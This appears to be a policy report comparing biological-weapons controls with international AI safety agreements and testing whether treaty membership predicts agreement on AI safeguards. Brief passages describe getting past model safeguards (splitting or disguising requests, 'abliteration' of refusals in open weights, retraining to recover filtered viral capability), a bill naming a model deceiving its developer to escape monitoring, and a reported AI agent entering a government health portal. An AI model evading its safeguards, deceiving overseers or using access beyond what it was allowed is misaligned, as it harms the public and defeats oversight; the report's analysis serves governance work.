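| US screening policy, 2026 | Federally funded purchases of DNA, RNA and synthesisers | Orders of at least 50 nucleotides | NIST on standards | Tests, records and loss of funding |

Officials can apply the CWC, the Australia Group's rules and the American screening policy by checking an item against a list, without first judging anyone's motives. Resolution 1540 has no list of its own, and states have implemented it unevenly. Governments can list biological items, as the Australia Group does, even though many Western members oppose Russia's idea of using lists to judge compliance with the BWC. These positions are consistent because an export list only determines when an official asks about an item's purpose. The CWC likewise uses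 its schedules for reporting, while its ban depends on purpose.

A list is harder to write for gain-of-function research, because the dangerous organism may not exist until the experiment is over. The American research policy of July 2026 lists outcomes instead, so somebody has to predict whether an experiment will produce them. DNA screening is easier because software can examine a sequence before anyone makes it. But a sequence designed by AI may not resemble anything on the list, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to have NIST test screening software against such designs.

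A small membership is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. The CWC's 193 parties changed its schedules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group for conventional arms and dual-use goods, has about as many members as the Australia Group and also works by consensus, but Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia blocked updates to its lists. To join the Australia Group, applicants must already have effective export controls, and every participant must agree to admit them. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. States could probably agree on laboratory standards in a similar group, but the governments they most wanted to restrain might stay outside it.

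The power to decide over objections helped the CWC and was essential to resolution 1540, which would have taken far longer as a treaty. The Australia Group works without that power because its members largely agree on the aim. Having the power does not guarantee a precise rule. The Security Council could have defined "appropriate" in 2004, but each permanent member had a veto, and a stricter text would probably have been harder to pass.

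Support from industry matters most for rules that businesses have to carry out. American DNA companies that screen orders lose money to competitors that do not, so a common rule would help them. Exporters benefit from the Australia Group because participants apply similar controls to the same item. Chemical manufacturers supported the CWC, whereas American officials cited the need to protect drug companies' secrets as a reason to reject the BWC protocol. Industry support is not essential, since Resolution 1540 passed without a comparable business interest. University virologists have a weaker reason to want a common rule, because they may lose grants or discoveries to laxer laboratories abroad but not customers.

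Most of these agreements followed a shocking event, such as the chemical attacks on Iran, the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the Salisbury poisoning. But such events have not always been enough. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in autumn 2001, and the BWC's parties did not revive the protocol. COVID-19 led to a Pandemic Agreement that still cannot open for signature.

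### What the general treaties contributed

Of the four cases, only the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the concrete rule in the treaty itself. It also requires each party to pass national laws and set up an authority to apply them, so in 2020 governments already had a way to apply the new schedules to laboratories and factories.

The Australia Group began eight years before the CWC opened for signature. Some developing states argued that the treaty's promise of free trade in chemicals would make the group's controls inadmissible. Participants now cite Article III of the BWC as a reason for their controls, and a country must belong to both the CWC and the BWC to join. The BWC therefore gave participants a legal justification for restricting biological exports, but they had to write the list of restricted items themselves, about 16 years after the treaty took effect.

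Resolution 1540 explicitly leaves states' rights and duties under both treaties unchanged. For private actors, it repeats much of what Article IV has required of BWC parties since 1975. If Article IV had worked well, states would have had most of the necessary biological laws in place by 2022, when the BWC had 184 parties, but they had only half of the possible biological measures on record. The 1540 Committee's standard set may include some measures that Article IV does not clearly require, but the gap is still good evidence that a general duty does not produce detailed national rules on its own.

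Of these rules, DNA screening owed the least to a treaty. Companies began it because they saw a danger in their own product, and the White House used its power over grants to make it compulsory. The BWC may become more useful as other countries write their own rules. An American law could reach suppliers that sell to Americans, but not a foreign company selling to a foreign customer. The BWC's Articles III and IV give the United States a reason to ask other governments to control those sales too.

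## What states have agreed on safeguards for AI models

No treaty obliges states to control what AI models can do. Since 2023 governments have instead adopted a series of declarations, only two of which have been signed by both the United States and China. Some individual governments have written binding rules, but only for their own markets.

### Declarations since 2023

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU at a summit in Britain. They agreed that the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and singled out biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of concern. Each country remained free to decide how to respond to these risks.

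At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described the biological risk more precisely, agreeing that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped private actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also planned to work on shared thresholds. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised to set and publish their own limits, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

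The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not develop the thresholds further. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined. US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while a British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity and did not do enough on national security. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi that was mostly about wider access to AI.

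Some governments then tried to go further without the United States and China. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but did not define any thresholds. The first signatories did not include France, Britain, Japan, India, South Korea, the United States or China, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which cautioned that not signing did not necessarily mean opposing the idea.

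| Text | United States | China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Understanding the risks of frontier models |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Wider access to AI |
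| Call for Control, September 2026 | Not on the first list | Not on the first list | Mandatory testing and a possible international institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | A common framework for evaluation |

The main message of a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November was that AI should be human-centred, well governed and benefit more people, according to the Finnish transport ministry. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister thought the meeting had heeded the September call.

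### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 government leaders, AI executives and researchers in Paris and online on 9 November 2026. The Canadian government's list of signatories to the resulting text, reproduced in Anadolu's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), has six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. The text remains open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists, while Google, Meta, the United States and China are on neither.

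The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They did not set a common risk limit, so even if an evaluation showed that a model gives dangerous help with a virus, no one would have to withhold the model.

Macron told reporters that participants had backed independent public assessments, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, but the text of the call is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with existing practice. They also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which has little effect in countries without such standards. The French safety group CeSIA complained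 that the call was too weak, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Britain wants to take international standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

### The White House accord

Six American companies made a separate set of promises to their own government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

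1. internal controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, including risks to biosecurity;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord created no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

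Until those standards appear, an auditor can check only whether a company follows its own controls. Similarly, an ISO 35001 auditor can certify a laboratory that handles a virus at the wrong containment level.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI at three summits in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, Trump told a reporter that they had talked about "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). In Washington in September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, but they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

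Accounts of Trump and Xi's third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. Trump said that the two sides wanted joint guardrails, without giving details. The next day his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China said, more broadly and vaguely, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in either side's written statements, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

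On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told leaders of Asia-Pacific economies that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The closest precedent is a narrower and clearer agreement from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*, although analysts said both governments were worried about AI-designed biological weapons. Even if Bessent's account is right, a rule about military decisions would not apply to a private person who uses a commercial model to plan an attack.

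### Where the law already binds companies

The EU has the most detailed binding rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies anywhere that offer general-purpose models in the EU. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

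Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

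China's binding rules focus on the content that AI services provide to the public. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. China's nonbinding AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024 and revised a year later, deals more directly with weapons. It warns that models could make knowledge of biological and other weapons easier to obtain, and it recommends countermeasures.

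The United States has no federal law on frontier models. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon that could kill more than 50 people.

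### Capability thresholds

Suppose a biology graduate who has never handled a dangerous virus asks an AI model how to do what the two ferret teams did and make bird flu spread between mammals. A capability threshold is the point at which the model's help would be dangerous enough to warrant stronger safeguards.

Companies set their own thresholds for adding safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI's equivalent threshold is whether a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Someone with basic technical training may or may not count as a novice, and "meaningful" and "significantly" leave room for judgement. Under the EU's code of practice, each signatory defines its own risk levels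 and justifies them to the European Commission. Californian law requires a company to publish its approach but does not prescribe one.

Governments use one measure to set thresholds for AI models, the amount of computation used in training. California's law starts at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Officials can check computation more easily than they can judge danger, but it is a poor guide to biological risk. A small model trained only on viral genomes could fall far below both thresholds and still be more useful to a virologist with bad intentions than a much larger general model.

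The countries behind the September call wanted thresholds that would bring governments together. The Trump administration's objection to global regulation would apply to any common limit. Companies object on more technical grounds that tests of how much AI models help with biological tasks are too immature to support a fixed numerical threshold. That objection is fair at present, but it also suits the companies, since a company that sets its own threshold can change it.

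### Testing before release

A developer can find out how much a model would help the graduate by asking it difficult laboratory questions, having experts try to extract a workable plan from it, or running a trial. In a trial, researchers give some novices the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets. This gives the best evidence because it measures what the model adds, but it is slow and expensive.

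The EU requires evaluation and, under its code, generally expects outside evaluators to take part. China requires assessment before public release, mostly of content. In the United States such testing is voluntary. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached agreements with leading developers for early access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI were among them, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

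Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a framework under which developers can give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. According to EY, the White House had shelved an earlier draft because officials and industry raised concerns about innovation. The order is mainly about cyberattacks, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes a classified process for measuring them. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how it covers biology.

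Compulsory testing would also need preparation, because a law cannot sensibly require models to pass a biological test until somebody has developed a credible one and trained independent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a blueprint for a US federal framework that relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. It concluded that the blueprint's list of obligations is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites.

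Signatories of the Paris Call agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format so that others could compare them. But the most informative results about viruses are likely to be sensitive, as they were in the ferret papers, because a detailed account of where a model helped would also be useful to an attacker. The results governments most need to compare will therefore probably be the hardest to compare, unless governments can create the kind of controlled access that nobody managed to set up in 2012.

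### Refusals, filters and training data

The model could refuse the graduate's request, or a separate filter could block the answer. China has the most exact rule on refusals. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers must build a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them in a test. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set of harmless questions. Most of the standard's detail concerns political and social content, and it treats biological weapons only as a longer-term concern. The EU code requires companies to reduce the biological risk but lets them choose how, and the White House accord is no more specific.

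Few governments or companies object to AI models refusing dangerous requests. Scientists do complain, because a vaccine researcher may ask the same question as someone seeking a weapon. Some companies have responded by giving vetted biologists broader access, which helps established institutions more than small laboratories in poor countries. Users can also get around refusals by disguising a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless.

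Developers can instead remove hazardous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for several small models. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and did little harm to their other abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on hazardous text, far more than models trained only to refuse. But they could still use dangerous information they were given, so the graduate could supply the missing papers or let the model search for them.

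Filtering has proved less durable in a model trained on genomes. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the data for its Evo 2 model. James Black and colleagues (2025) later retrained a version on 110 human viruses and recovered some of the missing ability. No major jurisdiction requires companies to filter out biological data. The EU code lists data filtering as a possible measure. China's standard bars sources in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, but it would normally allow a collection of virology papers. Developers may resist a stricter rule because the same papers help models with medicine.

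### Limits on open weights

Every safeguard so far is easier to maintain when a company runs the model on its own servers. Once it publishes the weights, a user can retrain the model or apply "abliteration", a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and removes it. The graduate could do this at home with modest equipment, without leaving a record the company could see.

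Governments disagree more about open weights than about any other safeguard, and economic interest explains much of it:

- **The United States** considered restrictions in 2024, when a Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify them and recommended monitoring. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American ones.
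- **China** promotes open models too, and its companies publish many of the strongest. The revised Chinese framework also warns that defects and misuse can spread through them.
- **The EU** exempts open models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.
- **France** has Mistral AI, which publishes many of its models, and Macron's call tries to satisfy both camps. Developers acknowledged the risk of removing safeguards and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". They did not agree on how to do both.

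Supporters of open weights argue that researchers can study the models, hospitals can run them without sending patient records abroad, and countries without large AI companies need not depend on a few American or Chinese ones. They also argue that a release should be judged against what an attacker could learn anyway, so blocking it changes little if another open model or a library already offers the same help. Opponents answer that each release may be slightly more useful to attackers than the last, so this comparison always makes the next one look harmless, and that a mistaken release cannot be undone.

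The disagreement therefore depends on how much extra help a new model gives after someone removes its safeguards, which developers can test. OpenAI filtered the training data for its gpt-oss models, and before releasing them in August 2025 it retrained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology. It judged that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold. No government has made such a test a condition of release. Requiring one would be more precise than allowing or forbidding all open weights, but the rule would still depend on a threshold that companies choose.

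American export controls can restrict a model that runs on its developer's servers more easily than one whose weights are published. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most advanced weights, but it exempted published ones, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. The exemption resembled the one for fundamental research that covered the ferret studies. In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to remove them from public access, a step the Center for American Progress called unprecedented. Officials could do this because the models ran on servers under the company's control, but the same order would have achieved very little against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

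### Incident reports

Governments agree more readily on reporting than on limits. The September call, the Paris Call and the US-China safety channel all include some form of warning to others. Signatories of the Paris Call only explored "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so companies still have no common place to send reports.

Binding rules are more specific. Under the EU code, a company must report a death within ten days and serious harm to health within 15. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following: someone accesses, changes or steals the model's weights without authorisation, a catastrophic risk causes harm, the developer loses control of the model, or the model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

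In the running example, the graduate's request would probably not fall under any of the bill's four headings if no harm followed, even if the model answered it in full. This is a serious gap, because a biological warning is most useful before an outbreak. Companies would have reasons to oppose a broader duty, since they would have to share users' conversations and cannot easily distinguish a plot from a student's curiosity.

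Other incidents suggest that voluntary reports arrive late. The magazine Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, entered an Australian government health data portal in June 2026 and that OpenAI did not tell the government until September.

### Where AI rules meet biology rules

The U.S. government's July 2026 research policy ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but treats *in silico* work separately. Scientists may still use federal money to build computational models and to design new biological agents with them, as long as no entity of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent.

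A federally funded team could therefore design a more transmissible flu virus on a computer, but could not use federal money to build it. If the project involved an institution that the US government lists as a concern, even the computer work would be ineligible for federal money. The exemption for computer work protects much harmless research, including vaccine design, and a sequence in a file cannot infect anyone. But the policy also counts dangerous knowledge as a harm, and a file is easy to send. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology, but the group will have no mandate to restrict them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects.

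This leaves the main control at the step where a digital design is made into a physical molecule. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the companies' chief executives, signed the June 2026 letter asking Congress to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The signatories warned that AI might weaken the "knowledge barriers" that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. They had a good case for screening, which would also place the duty on DNA suppliers and cost AI companies nothing.

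Delegates to the BWC have also begun to discuss the subject. Opening the Working Group's session on 17 August 2026, Frederico Meyer cited recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. In the best-known case, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced in September 2025 that they had used AI to design complete, working viruses that infect bacteria. According to CBW Events, Meyer saw both medical opportunities and new security problems, and warned that "a gap may emerge" between these capabilities and the collective ability to govern them.

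Neither Meyer's remarks nor the *in silico* clause deals with AI models themselves. Even if a review conference confirmed that Article I covers a virus designed by AI, as the parties' earlier declarations already imply, governments would still have to decide whether a company may publish the weights of the model that designed it.

### Differences from pathogen research

Most work on dangerous pathogens takes place in public institutions or depends on public grants, so the United States can regulate it by attaching conditions to its funding. The leading AI developers raise their own money. The government can offer them contracts, threaten export controls or persuade them to sign an accord, but it has no equivalent of withholding a grant. Rules for AI companies are therefore more likely to need legislation than rules for virologists.

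There are also far fewer leading AI companies than laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens. Six companies signed the White House accord, whereas the EU's listed pathogens alone appeared in about 100 Dutch papers a year. A regulator could put inspectors in every leading AI company, and large data centres are harder to hide than a laboratory freezer. But these companies employ many of the people who understand the models best, and they compete with one another. Because most of them are American or Chinese, a declaration that neither government signs leaves out most of the leading companies.

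Staff can lock up a dangerous virus, count the vials and destroy them, although the virus can multiply if it escapes. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them perfectly, and the copies do not need cold storage or skilled staff to survive, so quarantine cannot contain them. A copied model is still a less immediate danger than an escaped virus, because someone who wants to cause an outbreak must also do difficult laboratory work.

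AI models also change quickly. The ferret dispute lasted from September 2011 to June 2012, and the viruses did not change in that time. A committee that took nine months to assess an AI model would probably finish after the developer had replaced it. Biological Weapons Convention review conferences are five years apart, while all the AI declarations since Bletchley were made within three years. A threshold based on today's tests would become outdated, as a list of agents does. The EU tried to allow for this by letting the Commission change its computation threshold without new legislation, and by leaving the details of testing to a code that it can revise.

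## Whether treaty consensus predicts agreement on AI safeguards

Governments might approach viruses and AI models with the same habits, even though the two differ in many ways. A government that has accepted a general commitment on one dangerous technology may be more willing to accept precise rules on another. If so, the membership list of the Biological Weapons Convention would help predict which states will agree on AI safeguards.

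The hypothesis is that BWC members are more likely than other states to accept the same concrete rule on AI models, one that specifies the activity covered, the threshold, who decides and what checks apply. Such rules barely exist yet, since only the EU has binding common rules for the most capable models, and even those leave companies to set their own risk levels. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is a looser test of agreement, but it should favour the hypothesis, because a general attitude to dangerous technology ought to show up most easily in a general declaration.

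### Membership as a predictor

Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley, and 27 of them belong to the BWC. The exception is Israel, which appears among the non-signatories in UNODA's *Lists of States Parties, Signatory States and Non-Signatory States*. With today's BWC membership, the world's states divide as follows:

| | Signed at Bletchley | Did not sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC party | 27 | 162 | 189 |
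| Not a party | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 28 | 169 | 197 |

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change a forecast. It divides how common the evidence is among cases with the outcome by how common it is among cases without it:

(27/28) ÷ (162/169) ≈ 0.964 ÷ 0.959 ≈ 1.006

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. A randomly chosen state has a 14.2% chance of being a Bletchley signatory. If the state belongs to the BWC, the chance is 14.3%, so BWC membership is almost no help in predicting whether a state signed.

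Britain had not invited most of the 169 states, so they did not refuse to sign. The United States and China are a better comparison because both could have signed most of the AI texts. The United States has been a BWC party since 1975 and China since 1984, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Of the six main AI texts since 2023, both signed two, each signed one that the other did not, and neither signed the latest two. Their BWC membership did not change during this period, so it cannot explain why they agreed on some texts and not on others.

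Israel also signed the Seoul ministerial statement of 2024, which described the danger of AI models helping private actors to make biological weapons. It therefore accepted more specific language on AI and biological weapons than China, a BWC party, did. But one country is weak evidence. If Israel had not signed at Bletchley, none of the eight non-parties would have, and that would also have been weak evidence for the hypothesis, because if every state had a one in seven chance of signing, eight states would all fail to sign about 29% of the time.

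### Agreement on general text

Almost every state passes the membership test, so a finer predictor is whether governments had adopted a general text on the particular question in dispute. The disputes and successes so far can be sorted this way:

| Question | General text that states shared | Common concrete rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which pathogen experiments are too dangerous | BWC, Article I | No |
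| What scientists may publish | BWC, Articles III and X | No |
| Laboratory standards and codes of conduct | BWC conference statement on codes, 2006 | No |
| Checks on biological research | BWC, Articles V and VI | No |
| Refused exports of biological equipment | BWC, Articles III and X | No |
| Sharing pathogens and vaccines | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Not yet |
| AI model safeguards worldwide | Bletchley Declaration | No |
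| Export lists for chemicals, from 1985 | Only a ban on use in war | Yes, among participants |
| Export lists for biology | BWC, Article III | Yes, among participants |
| Schedules of chemicals | Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes |
| Keeping weapons from private actors | BWC, Article IV | Partly |
| Screening DNA orders | BWC, Articles III and IV | Only in the United States, for federal grantees |
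| AI model safeguards in the EU | Bletchley Declaration | Partly |

All seven questions without a common rule had a shared general text, as did five of the six with at least a partial rule. The likelihood ratio is (5/6) ÷ (7/7), or about 0.83, which taken literally means that agreement is slightly less likely when there is a shared text.

The ratio should not be taken literally, because it depends on a few judgements. The chemical export lists came eight years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Geneva Protocol already banned the use of chemical weapons. If the protocol counts as a shared text, the ratio is exactly 1. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, two years before the Bletchley Declaration, so the declaration arguably played no part in it. Removing that text lowers the ratio to 0.67.

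The sample is also skewed, because nearly all these disputes arose in areas where governments had already adopted a general text. The table can therefore hardly show how often governments agree on rules without one. It does show that a general text is not enough to produce agreement, and that forecasters need to know how much states committed to by accepting it.

### Shallow agreements

States keep most of their treaty promises, and in the early 1990s some scholars concluded from this that enforcement mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, offered a less optimistic explanation. They imagined a school district that cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75% and finds that its orchestras make no more mistakes than a rival district's. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which commitments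 to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating treaties that they expect to break.

A treaty's depth is how much it changes what states do, compared with what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to lower them. Both gain from the cut, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get larger. The countries keep the agreement only if cheating is punished by a long enough return to high tariffs. A 5% cut needs a punishment lasting two periods, and even a permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumed payoffs, but the general point is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

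Downs and colleagues then looked at real agreements. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let the number of weapons grow by 50–70%. Later treaties cut nuclear arsenals substantially with little provision for punishment, which seems to contradict the theory. Downs and colleagues doubted that these treaties were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet system was collapsing and Moscow might have cut its forces anyway. They may be right, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a defender of the theory can always dismiss a contrary case as shallow.

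The BWC fits the theory well. Most parties had no biological weapons, so joining required little change from them. Compliance would have required a great deal of change from the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty but violated it. The Bletchley Declaration required even less than the BWC, since it left each government free to choose its response.

The theory suggests that governments will agree first on AI safeguards that companies already use, such as refusing requests for help with weapons. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would require a bigger change from the United States and China, whose companies compete partly by releasing models. Each government would want assurance that the other would be penalized for breaking the ban.

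Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states may be able to set deeper rules than a large one, but they say they do not know whether governments have to choose between depth and broad membership. They also think that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A serious AI incident might therefore make a deep rule attractive to governments that now oppose it.

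### Treaties that select their members

Even a demanding treaty may have compliant members only because the states that join were already inclined to comply. Von Stein (2005) tested this in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. In those four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of countries that had already signed.

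An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated that the commitment made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model that tried to account for unmeasured reasons for joining, such as a government's belief in open markets, and estimated the effect at about 13 points. In von Stein's account, the treaty mostly drew in states that were already inclined to comply and did little to constrain them.

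Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. Ratification takes political effort, so mainly governments that intend to comply will attempt it. Breaking the promise later damages their reputation, which gives them a reason to comply when conditions change. A government might also remove its restrictions early because it plans to sign, so the treaty would be partly responsible for the earlier improvement.

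Simmons and Hopkins also criticised von Stein's method. Her model included a variable that almost perfectly predicted which countries had signed, so its estimates are unreliable. When they ran the model without the correction for selection, the treaty's estimated effect in the second year after a country's last restriction was 16.4 points, up from 12.9 with the correction. Selection therefore accounted for only about 3.5 points, and most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each handled time. They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and found effects close to the original estimate.

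Forecasters don't have to settle whether treaties change behaviour, because membership can still help predict what governments will do if the treaty screens out those unlikely to comply. But a treaty screens only if joining is difficult. The International Monetary Fund generally discouraged countries from accepting Article VIII until they had lifted their restrictions on current payments. The BWC has no entrance test, so nearly every government has been able to join.

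The Australia Group requires applicants to have effective export controls already. Its members include 16 of the 28 Bletchley signatories but only 26 of the other 169 states. Knowing that a state belongs to the group therefore raises the chance that it signed from 14% to 38%, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7. This does not show that membership prepares governments for AI policy, because the members are mostly wealthy countries, which Britain was more likely to invite. China signed at Bletchley without belonging to the group, so the better predictor fails for one of the two most important countries.

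*The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (Lupu, 2013) argues that researchers have to account for states' preferences about treaties before they can estimate a treaty's effects. Lupu estimates those preferences and compares states that were similarly likely to join. A treaty that almost every state has joined reveals very little about their preferences because it does not distinguish one state from another. A forecaster would learn more from a government's whole treaty record, especially the demanding agreements it accepted or refused.

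### Agreement by vague wording

Governments that want different rules can often agree on a word, such as "appropriate", that each interprets differently. The disagreement returns when someone has to apply the word. Article X of the BWC has this problem. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), no protocol or institution supports it, so each party decides for itself what the article covers and what counts as compliance.

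The defence of vague texts is that they give states time to agree on specifics. States agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985 and adopted limits on specific chemicals two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts came before states ratified the protocol, and cite research suggesting that the protocol largely confirmed what polluters were ready to do. Even so, the convention gave governments a framework for adopting precise limits once they were willing to accept them.

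Vague wording can also hide a lack of agreement. Governments reached consensus on the Mediterranean Plan, an effort to control pollution in the Mediterranean Sea, by removing any meaningful limits on dumping. Downs and colleagues call the plan an embarrassing failure and report that pollution increased.

Governments with very different positions can sign the same vague sentence, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they will accept later. The Paris Call of November 2026 supports independent evaluation of AI models "where appropriate". An AI company that wants inspectors in its offices and one that wants to choose its own evaluators could both sign that. Forecasters can learn more from governments that asked for stronger wording and were refused, because those requests show what the governments prefer.

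### Statistical evidence on treaty effects

The broadest evidence on treaties comes from a 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and his team. They searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects (Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*). Only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine their results (Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*).

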